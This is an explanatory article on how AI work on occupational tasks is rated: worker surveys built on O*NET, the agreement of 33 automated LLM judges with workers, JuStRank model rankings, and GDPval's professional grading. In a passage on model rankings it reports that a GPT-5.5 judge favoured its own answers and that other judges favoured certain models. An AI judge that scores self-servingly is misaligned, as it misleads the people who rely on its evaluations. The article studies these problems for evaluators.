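The tasks come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people do in each occupation. Many O\*NET tasks are physical, so the researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, estimate for each of 18,786 tasks whether a text-only AI would reduce the time a worker spends on it by more than 10%. They kept the 11,768 tasks (63%) that met this threshold.

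O\*NET tasks, such as preparing restaurant bills with itemised meals and sales tax, are too general to answer directly. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, therefore wrote six concrete versions of each task, called task instances, of up to about 150 words each. In one restaurant instance, the till has failed and a waiter must write three bills for a table of five, with half-price starters before 6 p.m. and different tax rates for food and alcohol. GPT-5 also checked that each instance represented a significant part of the task, needed only a text answer and included all the necessary information. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which GPT-5 could not produce enough valid instances.

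The answers came from 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Every model received the same prompt, with a limit of 700 words. One worker then rated five answers to the same instance, each from a different model. In the restaurant instance, two bills share a plate of squid that costs $6 at the reduced price, so a good answer charged $3 on each bill, while a poor one charged $6 on each.

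### The nine-point scale and the main results

Workers scored each answer as a manager would view it, using the nine-point scale described earlier. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the answer is not useful, 4 to 6 mean it needs major, moderate or minor edits, and 7 to 9 mean it is usable as is, with 8 meaning average quality.

These labels tie each number to something a worker can picture, which makes workers less likely to use the same number to mean different things. But scores up to 6 measure how much editing an answer needs, while scores from 7 up measure its quality, so a worker who would correct one sentence in an otherwise superb answer has to choose between a 6 and a 9. Workers also have to predict someone else's reaction, so two workers who agree about an answer may give different scores because their managers differ.

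The average score was 6.92, with a standard deviation of 1.94. Workers gave 60% of answers a 7 or higher, 49.7% an 8 or higher, and 27% a 9. Raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 would therefore lower the share of accepted answers by only about 10 percentage points. Many scores are near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to tell very good answers apart. Models released in 2025 were more likely than older ones to receive a 9, so this problem will probably get worse as AI improves.

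Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit*, a summary from MIT's business school, that the acceptance share varied by type of work, from below 50% for legal tasks to above 70% for installation, maintenance and repair. The share was only six or seven percentage points lower for tasks that took a person ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues concluded that AI progress is like a rising tide, improving performance on short and long tasks together. All of the models are now more than a year old, so the shares probably understate what current AI can do on the same tasks.

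Mertens warned in Murray's article that the success rates do not measure the share of tasks that employers can or should automate. Every survey prompt contained the information needed for the task, but a real employer might first have to gather it from several systems and people.

### Who the raters were

Mertens and colleagues recruited workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. Participants had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on the site and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. The experience rule keeps out people who could not recognise a bad legal memo or lesson plan. In the March 2026 version of the study, it excluded 21% of those who tried to take the survey.

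However, participants reported their own experience, and the fee gave them a reason to exaggerate. The researchers could confirm the work history of some participants in some occupations, and found no meaningful difference between their responses and those of others who passed the screening. This is reassuring for those occupations, but false claims may be more common in occupations where real workers are scarce on Prolific. Six months of experience is also a low bar for predicting what a manager would accept.

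The researchers did not tell participants that AI had written the answers. Otherwise, people who distrust AI might have marked the answers down, and enthusiasts might have marked them up. Some participants may have guessed anyway, because AI writing is often recognisable. Asking participants at the end who they thought wrote the answers would show how well the concealment worked. Concealment also changes what the scores mean, since people may judge a colleague's work more kindly than a machine's.

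### What the workers saw

Workers first judged whether each instance was realistic and representative of the task. If a worker said it was not, the researchers replaced it in the survey. They also discarded ratings from workers who did not agree that they had enough information to judge the answers. These checks reduce guesswork, but they may also remove messy or ambiguous work, on which AI might do worse.

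The 700-word limit meant that a worker had at most 3,500 words of answers to read, but it suits short tasks, such as a restaurant bill, better than large projects. One instance requires a nine-month programme to train future leaders at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, including selection criteria, a curriculum, a budget of $150,000 and a plan for measuring results. The worker who rated the answers estimated that this would take a week. In 700 words, an AI model can only outline such a programme. A strict worker might mark the outline down for missing detail. If a lenient worker gave it a 7 because the exercise seemed to require only an outline, that score would not show that AI can do a week's work.

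The order of the answers can also affect scores, for instance if workers tire by the fifth answer or if a mediocre answer looks good after a terrible one. Random ordering spreads these effects evenly over the AI models, though it does not remove them. Mertens and colleagues began randomizing the order in February 2026, after collecting 12,640 of the ratings in a fixed order.

The researchers fitted curves to both groups of ratings. For a task that takes two and a half hours, the curves give acceptance shares of about 60% with a fixed order and 61% with a random one. Starting from 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the share by about nine percentage points in the fixed-order group and six in the randomized group. The order may not be the cause of this difference, because the groups also took the survey at different times. In the extract that Lyu and Thompson analysed, an answer's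 position accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in workers' scores. The fixed order is therefore a small problem for the overall acceptance share and a larger one for comparisons between AI models that usually appeared in different positions.

### Excluding 43% of the data

The survey contained four attention checks, questions that catch people who are not reading. Mertens and colleagues excluded anyone who failed more than one, which removed 11.6% of participants. They also excluded people who gave nearly the same score to every answer, reported implausible task times, spent very little time on the pages or contradicted themselves. In total they excluded 43.0% of the data they collected and recruited new participants to replace it.

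Such a high rate suggests that careless responses are common in paid online surveys, and that without these checks an evaluator would be comparing a judge partly with noise. Even after the exclusions, about 41% of the remaining ratings came from workers who had failed exactly one attention check. Those workers' ratings show nearly the same decline in acceptance with task length as everyone else's, but are less sensitive to differences between AI models. Among workers who passed all four checks, the odds of acceptance (accepted answers divided by rejected ones) rose by about 51% for each year later a model was released, compared with about 40% among workers who failed one check. This is probably because some of the second group read the answers less carefully.

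Excluding many workers carries two risks. A worker who thinks five answers are equally good will give them equal scores, and a rule against repetitive responses may remove that worker. The remaining ratings would then overstate how much workers think the answers differ. Researchers could also choose, even unintentionally, exclusion rules that produce the result they expect. Mertens and colleagues reduced this second risk by registering their rules in advance, as Lyu and Thompson report. To check for the first, researchers can recalculate the main results with each excluded group put back. They should tell readers if including the repetitive raters moves the acceptance share by several points.

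### One rating per answer or several?

Almost every answer in the survey has a rating from only one worker. With a fixed budget, researchers can either collect one rating each for many answers or several ratings each for fewer answers. Suppose they can afford N ratings and collect m for each answer. They then cover N ÷ m answers, and if the answers and ratings are independent:

variance of the overall mean = (m × between-answer variance + within-answer variance) ÷ N

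Between-answer variance measures how much the answers' average scores would differ if every target rater scored every answer. Within-answer variance measures how much raters' scores differ for the same answer. Extra ratings of an answer reduce only the uncertainty about that answer, while ratings of new answers also reduce uncertainty about the rest of the AI's work.

If the two variances are equal, collecting three ratings per answer instead of one doubles the variance from 2 units to 4. The table applies this to 60 ratings for a single occupation, using the survey's standard deviation of 1.94 and again assuming equal variances. The standard error is the typical distance between the sample's average score and the true average.

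| Ratings per answer | Answers covered | Standard error of the average score | Pairs of ratings of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.31 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.35 | 60 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.43 | 120 |

The true errors in this survey are larger, because a lenient worker raises the scores of five answers. Precision is hardly a concern for the survey as a whole. Under the same assumptions, 60,845 ratings give a standard error of 0.008 with one rating per answer and 0.011 with three. Spreading the ratings over more answers matters mainly for results about single occupations or AI models.

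Even with one rating per answer, individual occupations can have too few ratings. Lyu and Thompson split each occupation's ratings into two halves and checked whether occupations with high averages in one half also had high averages in the other. The reliability was only 0.093, where 1 is perfect. The part of the data they used had roughly 15 ratings per occupation, which is too few to tell which occupations AI serves best.

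Because the survey collected only one rating per answer, nobody can calculate human-human agreement. If a worker gives an answer 8 and a judge gives it 5, the judge's score may be too low or the worker may be unusually generous. The standard deviation of 1.94 doesn't show how much workers disagree, because it combines differences between answers with differences between workers. Without knowing that, it is hard to interpret a judge's correlation with workers' scores. If half of the variance comes from workers disagreeing about the same answer, even a judge that gave every answer its true average score would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with single workers' scores, but the same 0.71 would be a poor result if workers hardly disagreed.

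### A design with both

Researchers can get most of the benefit of both approaches by collecting one rating for most answers and several for a random subsample. In a survey of this size, they could draw 300 task instances at random within each job family, which gives 1,500 answers at five per instance. Two more workers from the same occupation would rate all five answers to each instance in a new random order, without seeing the first worker's scores.

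This would take 3,000 extra ratings. If the total had to stay at 60,845, the survey would cover 57,845 answers instead of 60,845, and the margin of error on the overall average would grow by less than 3%. The researchers would have three ratings for each of 1,500 answers. If the intraclass correlation for a single worker were 0.5, they could estimate it to within about 0.07, even if the five answers to each instance were so alike that they provided no more information than one.

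Because the three workers would rate the same five answers, the researchers could also separate differences in strictness from differences of opinion about quality. Workers differ in strictness if, for example, one scores all five answers two points lower than another. They differ in opinion if they prefer different answers. An evaluator could adjust a judge's scores for strictness, but not for differences of opinion.

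The subsample that gets second opinions has to be random. If researchers collected them only on surprising scores, they would underestimate agreement. If they collected them only in occupations with many workers on Prolific, the result might not hold for other occupations. A few workers could also rate the same answers again some weeks later, to show how much of the disagreement comes from individual workers rating inconsistently.

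### Does the rating scale affect agreement?

A much smaller experiment used the opposite design, with few answers and many ratings of each. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items, 25 from each of six existing AI tests. Every student scored every item three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in random order. Six AI judges did the same. Raters could give fractions, so a 3.5 on the 0-to-5 scale was equivalent to a 7 on the 0-to-10 scale.

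Li and colleagues compared the students' average score for each item with the judges' average, using the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale. The gap between the first two could be due to chance, because each estimate, based on 150 items, is uncertain by about 0.05 either way.

A few students having trouble with the 0–10 scale could explain much of its low result. All six judges agreed with the students less on that scale than on the 0–5 scale, but every comparison used the same 12 students, and part of the drop came from the six men among them. The reliability of the men's average score fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while the women's barely changed.

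The best scale also differed between tests. It was 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are and 0–10 for MT-Bench, whose open-ended answers most resemble those in the worker survey. Agreement on MT-Bench was 0.570 on the 0–10 scale and 0.517 on the 0–5 scale. With only 25 items per test, neither exception is firm evidence. Both MT-Bench figures are well below the overall 0.853, so the overall figure is a poor guide to open-ended work. Pooling six very different tests makes the items more varied, which raises the intraclass correlation.

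Li and colleagues changed only the range of numbers, so their experiment does not justify replacing the worker survey's nine labelled points with a 0–5 scale. An evaluator who wants to report an acceptance share needs a clear boundary between usable and unusable work, and the survey's labels for 6 and 7 provide one. In a pilot, researchers could randomly assign workers to the nine-point scale or to a shorter one with the same boundary, and keep the one on which workers agree more about whether an answer is usable.

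## Thirty-three automated judges compared with the worker survey

Lyu and Thompson also used the worker survey to test automated judges on job tasks. They had 33 judges score answers that workers had already rated, then checked whether the judges ranked the answers in the same order as the workers, gave similar scores and produced similar averages. They call this test O\*NET-Bench.

### The data and the judges

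Lyu and Thompson used an August 2026 extract of the survey, which had 45,796 ratings of answers from 47 AI models and variants. The July version of Mertens and colleagues' paper covers more ratings (60,845) but fewer models (41). The reason for the difference is unclear because Lyu and Thompson compare their count only with the 17,205 ratings in an earlier version of that paper.

The extract is split into 36,649 ratings for training judges, 4,646 for validation and 4,501 for the main test. No task or worker appears in more than one part, so a trained judge can't do well by learning that a certain worker is generous or that a certain task is easy. But the same AI models wrote answers in all three parts, so a trained judge could still learn that workers like one model's style.

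Each of the 33 judges is a combination of a language model, a prompt and settings. The models come from the Claude, GPT, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. Some judges scored one answer at a time, and others saw all the answers (usually five) to a task instance together. Some prompts included a worked example with a worker's scores. Twenty of the judges use the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and half of those use versions that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on the workers' ratings. A result that holds for 29 of the 33 judges is therefore much weaker evidence than 29 independent results would be.

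### Ordering agreement

Lyu and Thompson measure ordering agreement with pair accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge puts in the worker's order, with ties counting as half. They report a second figure alongside it:

pair coverage = pairs the judge does not tie ÷ all pairs the worker scored differently

Suppose a worker scores five answers 4, 6, 7, 7 and 9, and a judge scores them 5, 5, 6, 8 and 7. The worker's scores differ in nine of the ten pairs. The judge puts seven of those nine in the same order, reverses one and ties one. A tie counts as half, so pair accuracy is 7.5 ÷ 9, or 0.83. Pair coverage is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. A judge that guesses or gives every answer the same score gets a pair accuracy of about 0.5.

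Pair coverage shows which judges do well only on the few pairs they separate. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly every answer an 8, so it separated only 5.1% of the pairs. It ordered 63% of those as the worker had, but its pair accuracy was 0.507.

All 33 judges did better than chance, with a median pair accuracy of 0.631. The best judge, a fine-tuned Qwen model that saw the answers together, reached 0.658, so it still did not match the worker's preference in about a third of the pairs.

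A much simpler model did almost as well. Lyu and Thompson trained it to predict workers' scores from the words in an answer, using TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in that answer and rare in others. The model ignores word order and had no access to the task or the occupation, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. Its pair accuracy was 0.643, higher than the median judge's.

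A pair accuracy of 0.63 is therefore no evidence that a judge has checked the arithmetic in a restaurant bill. An answer's vocabulary reflects its length and detail, and can also reveal which AI model wrote it. Another program, which used only an answer's length and its position in the survey, reached 0.592.

This doesn't prove that the judges rely on vocabulary too. The word-frequency program learned from 36,649 worker ratings, while most of the judges had only a few examples or none. But ordering agreement on these data can't distinguish a judge that responds to the content of the work from one that responds to its style. Researchers could test for the difference by giving judges two answers of similar length from the same AI model, one of which contains a serious mistake.

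### Score-level agreement

The judges differed from the workers much more in the level of their scores. Twenty-nine judges scored lower than the workers on average and four scored higher, with a median bias of −1.18 points on the nine-point scale. All 33 differences were larger than chance would explain.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest judge, at −3.23 points, and scored 86% of the answers lower than the worker did. On the survey's labels, a drop of that size is the difference between an answer of average quality that needs no edits and one that needs moderate edits. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Opus, which may score differently.

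| Judge or program | Pair accuracy | Mean bias | Acceptance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen, answers together | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, one answer at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one answer at a time | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Word-frequency program | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |
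| Same score for every answer (6.92) | 0.500 | −0.05 | 0% |
| Workers | | | 61.1% |

Opus and the fine-tuned Qwen judge that saw one answer at a time have nearly the same pair accuracy, but their scores are 4.4 points apart on average. Pair accuracy therefore gives an evaluator almost no basis for choosing between them, even though 3% of the answers are acceptable by one judge's scores and 90% by the other's.

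The Qwen judge still scored answers too high after it was fine-tuned on the workers' own ratings. When it saw answers one at a time, it gave 89.8% of them an 8 or a 9 and never gave a 7. One possible reason is that Lyu and Thompson ran it with a setting that always returns the most likely output. The most common score in the training data was 9, so a judge run this way will return high scores nearly every time, even for answers that have a fair chance of a low one.

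Lyu and Thompson also tried taking averages and majority votes over five runs of the same judge and over three different judges. The combined scores were still about 1.2 to 1.5 points below the workers', because nearly all the judges were harsh and their errors did not cancel.

### How a bias of 0.12 becomes an error of 17 points

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is the judge mentioned earlier. It had the smallest mean bias of the 33, at +0.12, but its acceptance share was 17.3 percentage points too high. The standard deviation of its scores was 0.83 times that of the workers' scores, and many of its scores fell near the pass mark of 7.

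Ten invented scores show how this happens:

| | Scores for ten answers | Average | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 6.8 | 60% |
| Judge | 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 6.9 | 80% |

The judge raises a 5 and a 6 to 7, which turns two rejected answers into accepted ones. It also lowers an 8 and a 9 to 7, and another 9 to 8, but those answers are still accepted. The increases and decreases nearly cancel out in the average, but the share of accepted answers rises.

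Bunched scores can also lower the acceptance share. The word-frequency program had a mean bias of only −0.05 but accepted 43.5% of the answers, because its predictions clustered around an average slightly below 7. In the extreme case, a program that gives every answer the training average of 6.92 has the same mean bias and accepts nothing.

Lyu and Thompson compared ways of choosing a judge. They split the test tasks in half at random 1,000 times, picked a judge on one half and measured the error in its acceptance share on the other. Picking the judge with the best pair accuracy gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points. Picking the judge with the smallest mean bias always selected GPT-OSS and gave an error of 17.3 points. Picking the judge whose acceptance share was closest to the workers' gave an error of 5.8 points and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018. That error is still large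 for a published rate, but calibration, covered in a later section, can reduce it.

### Averages for tasks and occupations

Reports on AI and work often give results for whole occupations, such as whether AI can do most of a paralegal's written tasks. Lyu and Thompson therefore counted the occupations in which more than half of the sampled answers were acceptable. Workers judged this to be true of 68.7% of the 307 occupations with enough ratings, while Opus judged it to be true of one.

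GPT-OSS's verdicts differed from the workers' in 30.9% of occupations. Calling every occupation acceptable would differ from the workers' verdicts in 31.3%, so the judge matched the workers only slightly more often than that baseline.

Judges that ordered pairs of answers more accurately did not tend to match the workers' averages more closely. Lyu and Thompson calculated how strongly each judge's averages for tasks and occupations correlated with the workers' averages. Across the 32 judges that scored nearly all the answers, pair accuracy had a correlation of −0.06 with this measure of agreement for tasks and 0.00 for occupations.

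### A prompt that improved the order and worsened the averages

Changing the prompt of a fine-tuned Qwen model improved its ordering agreement but reduced its aggregate agreement. The model had been scoring one answer at a time. Lyu and Thompson gave it a prompt that showed all the answers to an instance together and included a worked example. They first saw the effect in the test data. Before repeating the comparison on the validation data, which have different tasks and workers, they registered the direction and minimum size of three expected changes. All three met those criteria.

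| Correlation with workers' | One answer at a time | Answers together | Change | Change in validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for single answers | 0.214 | 0.263 | +0.049 | +0.033 |
| Averages for tasks | 0.215 | 0.096 | −0.119 | −0.112 |
| Averages for occupations | 0.254 | 0.087 | −0.167 | −0.108 |

A judge that sees five answers side by side can score them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 whether the whole set is strong or weak. This helps it rank the answers but makes a task that AI does badly look much like one that AI does well. Consistent with this explanation, differences between task instances accounted for 37.8% of the variation in scores when the judge saw one answer at a time, but only 18.1% when it saw the answers together.

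The result doesn't show that judges should always score answers one at a time. The new prompt showed the judge the answers together, but it also asked for a single score instead of a completed 35-field survey form. Lyu and Thompson made the same switch with six judges, and all six then ordered answers better. Only two clearly got worse on averages, and both were the same Qwen model, after one and two rounds of training. That training had used the one-at-a-time prompt, so the new prompt was unfamiliar to the model.

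The new prompt also increased the share of variation in the judge's scores explained by which AI model wrote the answer, from 13.2% to 34.6%. For the workers' scores, that share was 5.8%. Anyone using such a judge to rank AI models needs to know whether it is exaggerating real differences or favouring certain models.

### Judging answers and ranking AI models

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) studied how well judges rank AI models. They had 48 judges score answers from 63 AI models to the same 500 requests. Forty of the judges came from pairing each of ten language models with four kinds of prompt. The other eight were reward models, which are trained to output a single number for quality. They turned each judge's scores into a ranking of the 63 models and compared it with the ranking from people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

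The best judge's ranking of the AI models had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. Some small reward models ranked the AI models about as well as far larger language models did. Judges that scored higher on RewardBench, which tests how well a judge picks the better of two answers, did not always rank the models more accurately.

Judging individual comparisons and ranking models are different skills because a ranking depends on which model the errors favour as well as how many there are. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's in 60 of 100 comparisons. One judge agrees with people on 88 of the 100, but all 12 of its errors favour B, so A wins only 48 comparisons and the judge wrongly ranks B first. Another judge gets 30% of comparisons wrong, whichever model people preferred. A then wins about 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 comparisons, so this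 judge correctly ranks A first despite making more errors.

Gera and colleagues found this kind of favouritism in practice. Most of the judges overrated the model Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613, an early version of GPT-4, was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges.

Many judges also exaggerated real differences. When people preferred one model's answers about 80% of the time, one large Llama judge tended to prefer them more than 90% of the time. Judges that exaggerated more tended to produce better rankings (a correlation of 0.55), probably because random errors are less likely to reverse wider gaps. Such a judge is useful for choosing a model, but publishing its win rates would be misleading.

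Scoring more answers does not remove favouritism. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of AI models for which voters had a clear preference. For 22 of the pairs, each of their two best judges needed no more than 25 comparisons to identify the voters' favourite reliably. Their worst judge could not do so for 16 pairs, even with up to 100 comparisons per pair.

A correlation of 0.83 across 63 models may also overstate how useful a judge is for choosing between two good models. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a high ranking correlation is easier to reach when there are many systems of widely varying quality, even if the judge can't separate the best ones. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges and medical specialists generally agreed on the best AI model but ranked the others differently. One judge, GPT-5.5, favoured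 its own answers so much that its ratings correlated negatively with the specialists' (−0.20).

### Could noisy ratings explain the disagreement?

Each answer in O\*NET-Bench has a rating from only one worker, which limits the correlation any judge can reach. But random errors in those ratings do not bias the mean, because they cancel out over thousands of answers. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's bias runs from −3.36 to −3.11, so chance cannot account for a gap of three points.

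The ordering results are harder to interpret. A worker's general strictness doesn't affect them, because the same worker scored all the answers to an instance, but differences of opinion do. Suppose half of the variation in a worker's scores for one instance reflects workers' shared opinion of the answers, and the other half is peculiar to that worker. If both parts follow a bell curve, a judge whose scores matched the average opinion of every answer would have a pair accuracy of about 0.75. If only a quarter of the variation reflects shared opinion, the same judge would reach about 0.67, barely above the best real judge's 0.658. Without repeated ratings, nobody can tell whether 0.658 is poor or close to the maximum.

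Noise is an even bigger problem for the occupation averages, whose split-half reliability is 0.093. Under standard assumptions about measurement error, even a judge that gave the true average for every occupation would have a correlation of about √0.093, or 0.30, with the workers' averages. The fine-tuned Qwen judge's correlation of 0.254 with the old prompt is therefore close to the maximum. Its fall to 0.087 with the new prompt still needs an explanation, because Lyu and Thompson compared both prompts with the same worker averages.

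Random errors can shift the share of answers that workers accept, though they tend to cancel out in an average of scores that have no limits. If workers would give an answer 7.4 on average, some will give it a 6 and reject it. Workers also can't score an answer above 9, so errors on the best answers can only lower the score. The workers' 61.1% may differ somewhat from the share of answers that most workers would accept. But random errors by workers can't explain why two judges' scores give shares of 3.0% and 97.9% for the same answers.

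Some evidence also suggests that the workers answered the survey carefully. Lyu and Thompson had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini fill in the whole survey. On questions about the task, such as how long it takes and how costly a failure would be, the models' responses correlated with the workers' at 0.46 to 0.73. Random clicking could not produce such correlations. On the quality of the answers, no correlation was above 0.17. The workers may have been careful about the task questions and careless about the answers, or the judges' standards for good work may differ from the workers'.

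### Are the judges too harsh or the workers too lenient?

Lyu and Thompson treat the workers' ratings as the target, so a judge that gives lower scores than the workers is wrong by definition. That makes sense for measuring what workers would accept, but it is less suitable for measuring whether the work is good enough to use, because Opus's lower scores may reflect faults that the workers missed.

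Other studies show that human raters can be too generous. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 measures of empathy. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people rating chatbot answers rewarded dense text and long lists of references, and overlooked factual errors. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 AI answers. The researchers examined cases where the workers and the automated judge disagreed, and tended to side with the judge. Because the researchers had designed the test, their opinion is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

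Automated judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge and two of the researchers marked AI answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect. The researchers had the official answers and the relevant legal documents in front of them, so they were unlikely to accept an answer out of ignorance. In 10.8% of cases, the judge rejected an answer that the researchers accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected were factually right but left out detail.

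The judges' acceptance shares differ by up to 95 percentage points, so most of them must be wrong whatever the true figure is. Opus could therefore still be wrong even if the workers in the survey were too lenient.

If researchers collected several ratings per answer, a statistical model could separate the strictness of each rater from the quality of each answer. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies such a model, called a many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of summaries:

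log odds of the next higher score = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of that step on the scale

Researchers could fit this model to workers and judges together to estimate how much stricter Opus is than a typical worker. The estimate would not establish which of the two applies the right standard, because the model measures strictness only relative to other raters.

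To find out which scores are right, people outside the original study have to examine the disputed answers without knowing where each score came from. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare GPT-6 with a cheap judge called JEV. On a test of difficult comparisons in subjects such as mathematics and coding, the human reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed items and with JEV on one. Workplace writing seldom has a single correct answer, so reviewers would agree with one another less often and each answer would need several of them.

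In the worker survey, experienced managers from each occupation could review answers that the worker scored 7 or higher and Opus scored 6 or lower. They would look for specific faults and decide whether they would use each one as it stands. They should also review some answers on which the worker and Opus agreed, since both could have missed the same mistake. The original human ratings need the same scrutiny as the judge's. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a study of how people and AI models mark errors in texts, checked samples of both human and AI annotations. The AI models sometimes misread the data, for example by reporting that wind speeds were missing when they were there, but the quality of the crowdworkers' annotations also varied.

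Two further experiments could test whether the workers were too lenient or Opus too strict, without relying on anyone's opinion of the disputed answers. Researchers could plant a serious error in answers that workers had accepted, such as charging both diners in the restaurant exercise the full price of the shared squid, and show the altered answers to new workers. If most of the new workers still gave a 7 or higher, the survey's acceptance share would be too high. Researchers could also have Opus score documents that human employees had written and their managers had used without changes. If Opus scored most of those below 7 as well, its standard would be stricter than that of real workplaces.

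## GDPval: professionals and a judge compare work in pairs

In OpenAI's GDPval, unlike in the worker survey, several people graded each piece of AI work, so researchers could measure how often professionals agree with one another. Graders also compared the AI's work with a human professional's and said which was better, instead of scoring it on a scale.

### How the professionals graded

The full GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. Professionals with at least four years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. In one task, an audio technician must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor labelled. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

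In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported results for seven AI models on the 220 public tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three professionals from the relevant occupation graded each attempt. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work, and gave written reasons for their verdicts, which could be ties. This gave each model nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total.

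Using three attempts and three graders per task shows how much a model's work and the graders' opinions vary. But all nine comparisons on a task use the same human product, so if that professional did a poor job, the model could win all of them. Results for single occupations are also shaky, because each model's 45 comparisons cover only five tasks.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Work that lost was often still usable. When other professionals reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original graders and judged GPT-5's work better.

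### How blind were the comparisons?

OpenAI removed model names from the file names but left the style and content of the work unchanged. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Some graders may therefore have guessed which piece came from an AI and which from a person.

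Such guesses could have biased their verdicts for or against the AI. OpenAI could estimate the largest likely effect by telling a random half of the graders which piece the AI produced. If the AI's win rate hardly changed, occasional guesses would matter little.

### The judge and its agreement with professionals

OpenAI also built an automated judge from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues coded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's:

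agreement on one comparison = 1 − |person's verdict − judge's verdict|

If the professional and the judge both prefer the AI's work, agreement is 1. If one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, it is 0.5, and if they pick opposite winners, it is 0. The researchers calculated human-human agreement the same way, using every pair of professionals who graded the same piece of work.

Agreement averaged 65.7% between the judge and professionals, and 70.8% among the professionals themselves. Both figures compare individual raters, so averaging across raters does not inflate the judge's figure.

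However, a judge might be able to exceed 70.8%, depending on how the professionals' disagreements are spread across comparisons. If professionals split about 82 to 18 on every comparison, two of them would agree roughly 71% of the time, but a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a professional 82% of the time. If they were unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, two professionals would still agree 71% of the time, and no judge could do better. The highest rate a judge could reach is probably between 71% and 82%. OpenAI could narrow this range by checking how often each professional agrees with the other two when those two agree.

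The figures also exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which OpenAI marked as ungradable, for example because the judge had no internet access or handled sounds other than speech poorly. Three of the 12 were software tasks that needed programming languages other than Python, so the figures cover at most two of the five software developer tasks. The researchers also dropped any comparison in which the judge failed to return a valid score.

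The judge also lacked some of the fonts used in the human products, so parts of them didn't look as their makers intended. This may favour the AI's work, because a judge that penalises bad formatting could mark the human down for a fault that isn't in the original file.

The researchers calculated the published confidence intervals by resampling the grades for each piece of work while keeping the tasks fixed. The intervals therefore show how much agreement might change if the same work were graded again, but not how much it might change on new tasks.

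OpenAI offers the judge as a cheaper alternative but does not consider it "a full substitute for industry expert graders" and still recommends comparison by human experts.

### Would kappa have worked?

Patwardhan and colleagues reported no chance-corrected figure. They considered Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha "less directly applicable" because the verdicts are ordinal, ranked from loss to tie to win.

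The objection is fair for ordinary kappa and Fleiss' kappa, which give no partial credit when one grader calls a tie and another a loss. It doesn't apply to weighted kappa or alpha, which can take the order of win, tie and loss into account.

GDPval's measure is the same as the observed agreement in a weighted kappa with three categories and linear weights. Both give full credit when two verdicts match, half credit when they are adjacent and no credit when they are opposite. The only other quantity needed to calculate kappa is the agreement expected by chance.

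To illustrate, suppose that professionals and the judge each give 35% wins, 12% ties and 53% losses. If they gave these verdicts at random:

- One would choose a win and the other a loss in 2 × 0.35 × 0.53 = 37.1% of comparisons, which lose full credit.
- One would choose a win and the other a tie in 2 × 0.35 × 0.12 = 8.4%, which lose half credit, or 4.2 points.
- One would choose a tie and the other a loss in 2 × 0.12 × 0.53 = 12.7%, which also lose half credit, or 6.4 points.

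The total loss is 47.7 points, so chance agreement is 52.3%. The table combines this invented mix of verdicts with GDPval's real agreement figures.

| | Judge and professional | Two professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Chance agreement | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Agreement beyond chance | 13.4 points | 18.5 points |
| Most possible beyond chance | 47.7 points | 47.7 points |
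| Linear-weighted kappa | 0.28 | 0.39 |

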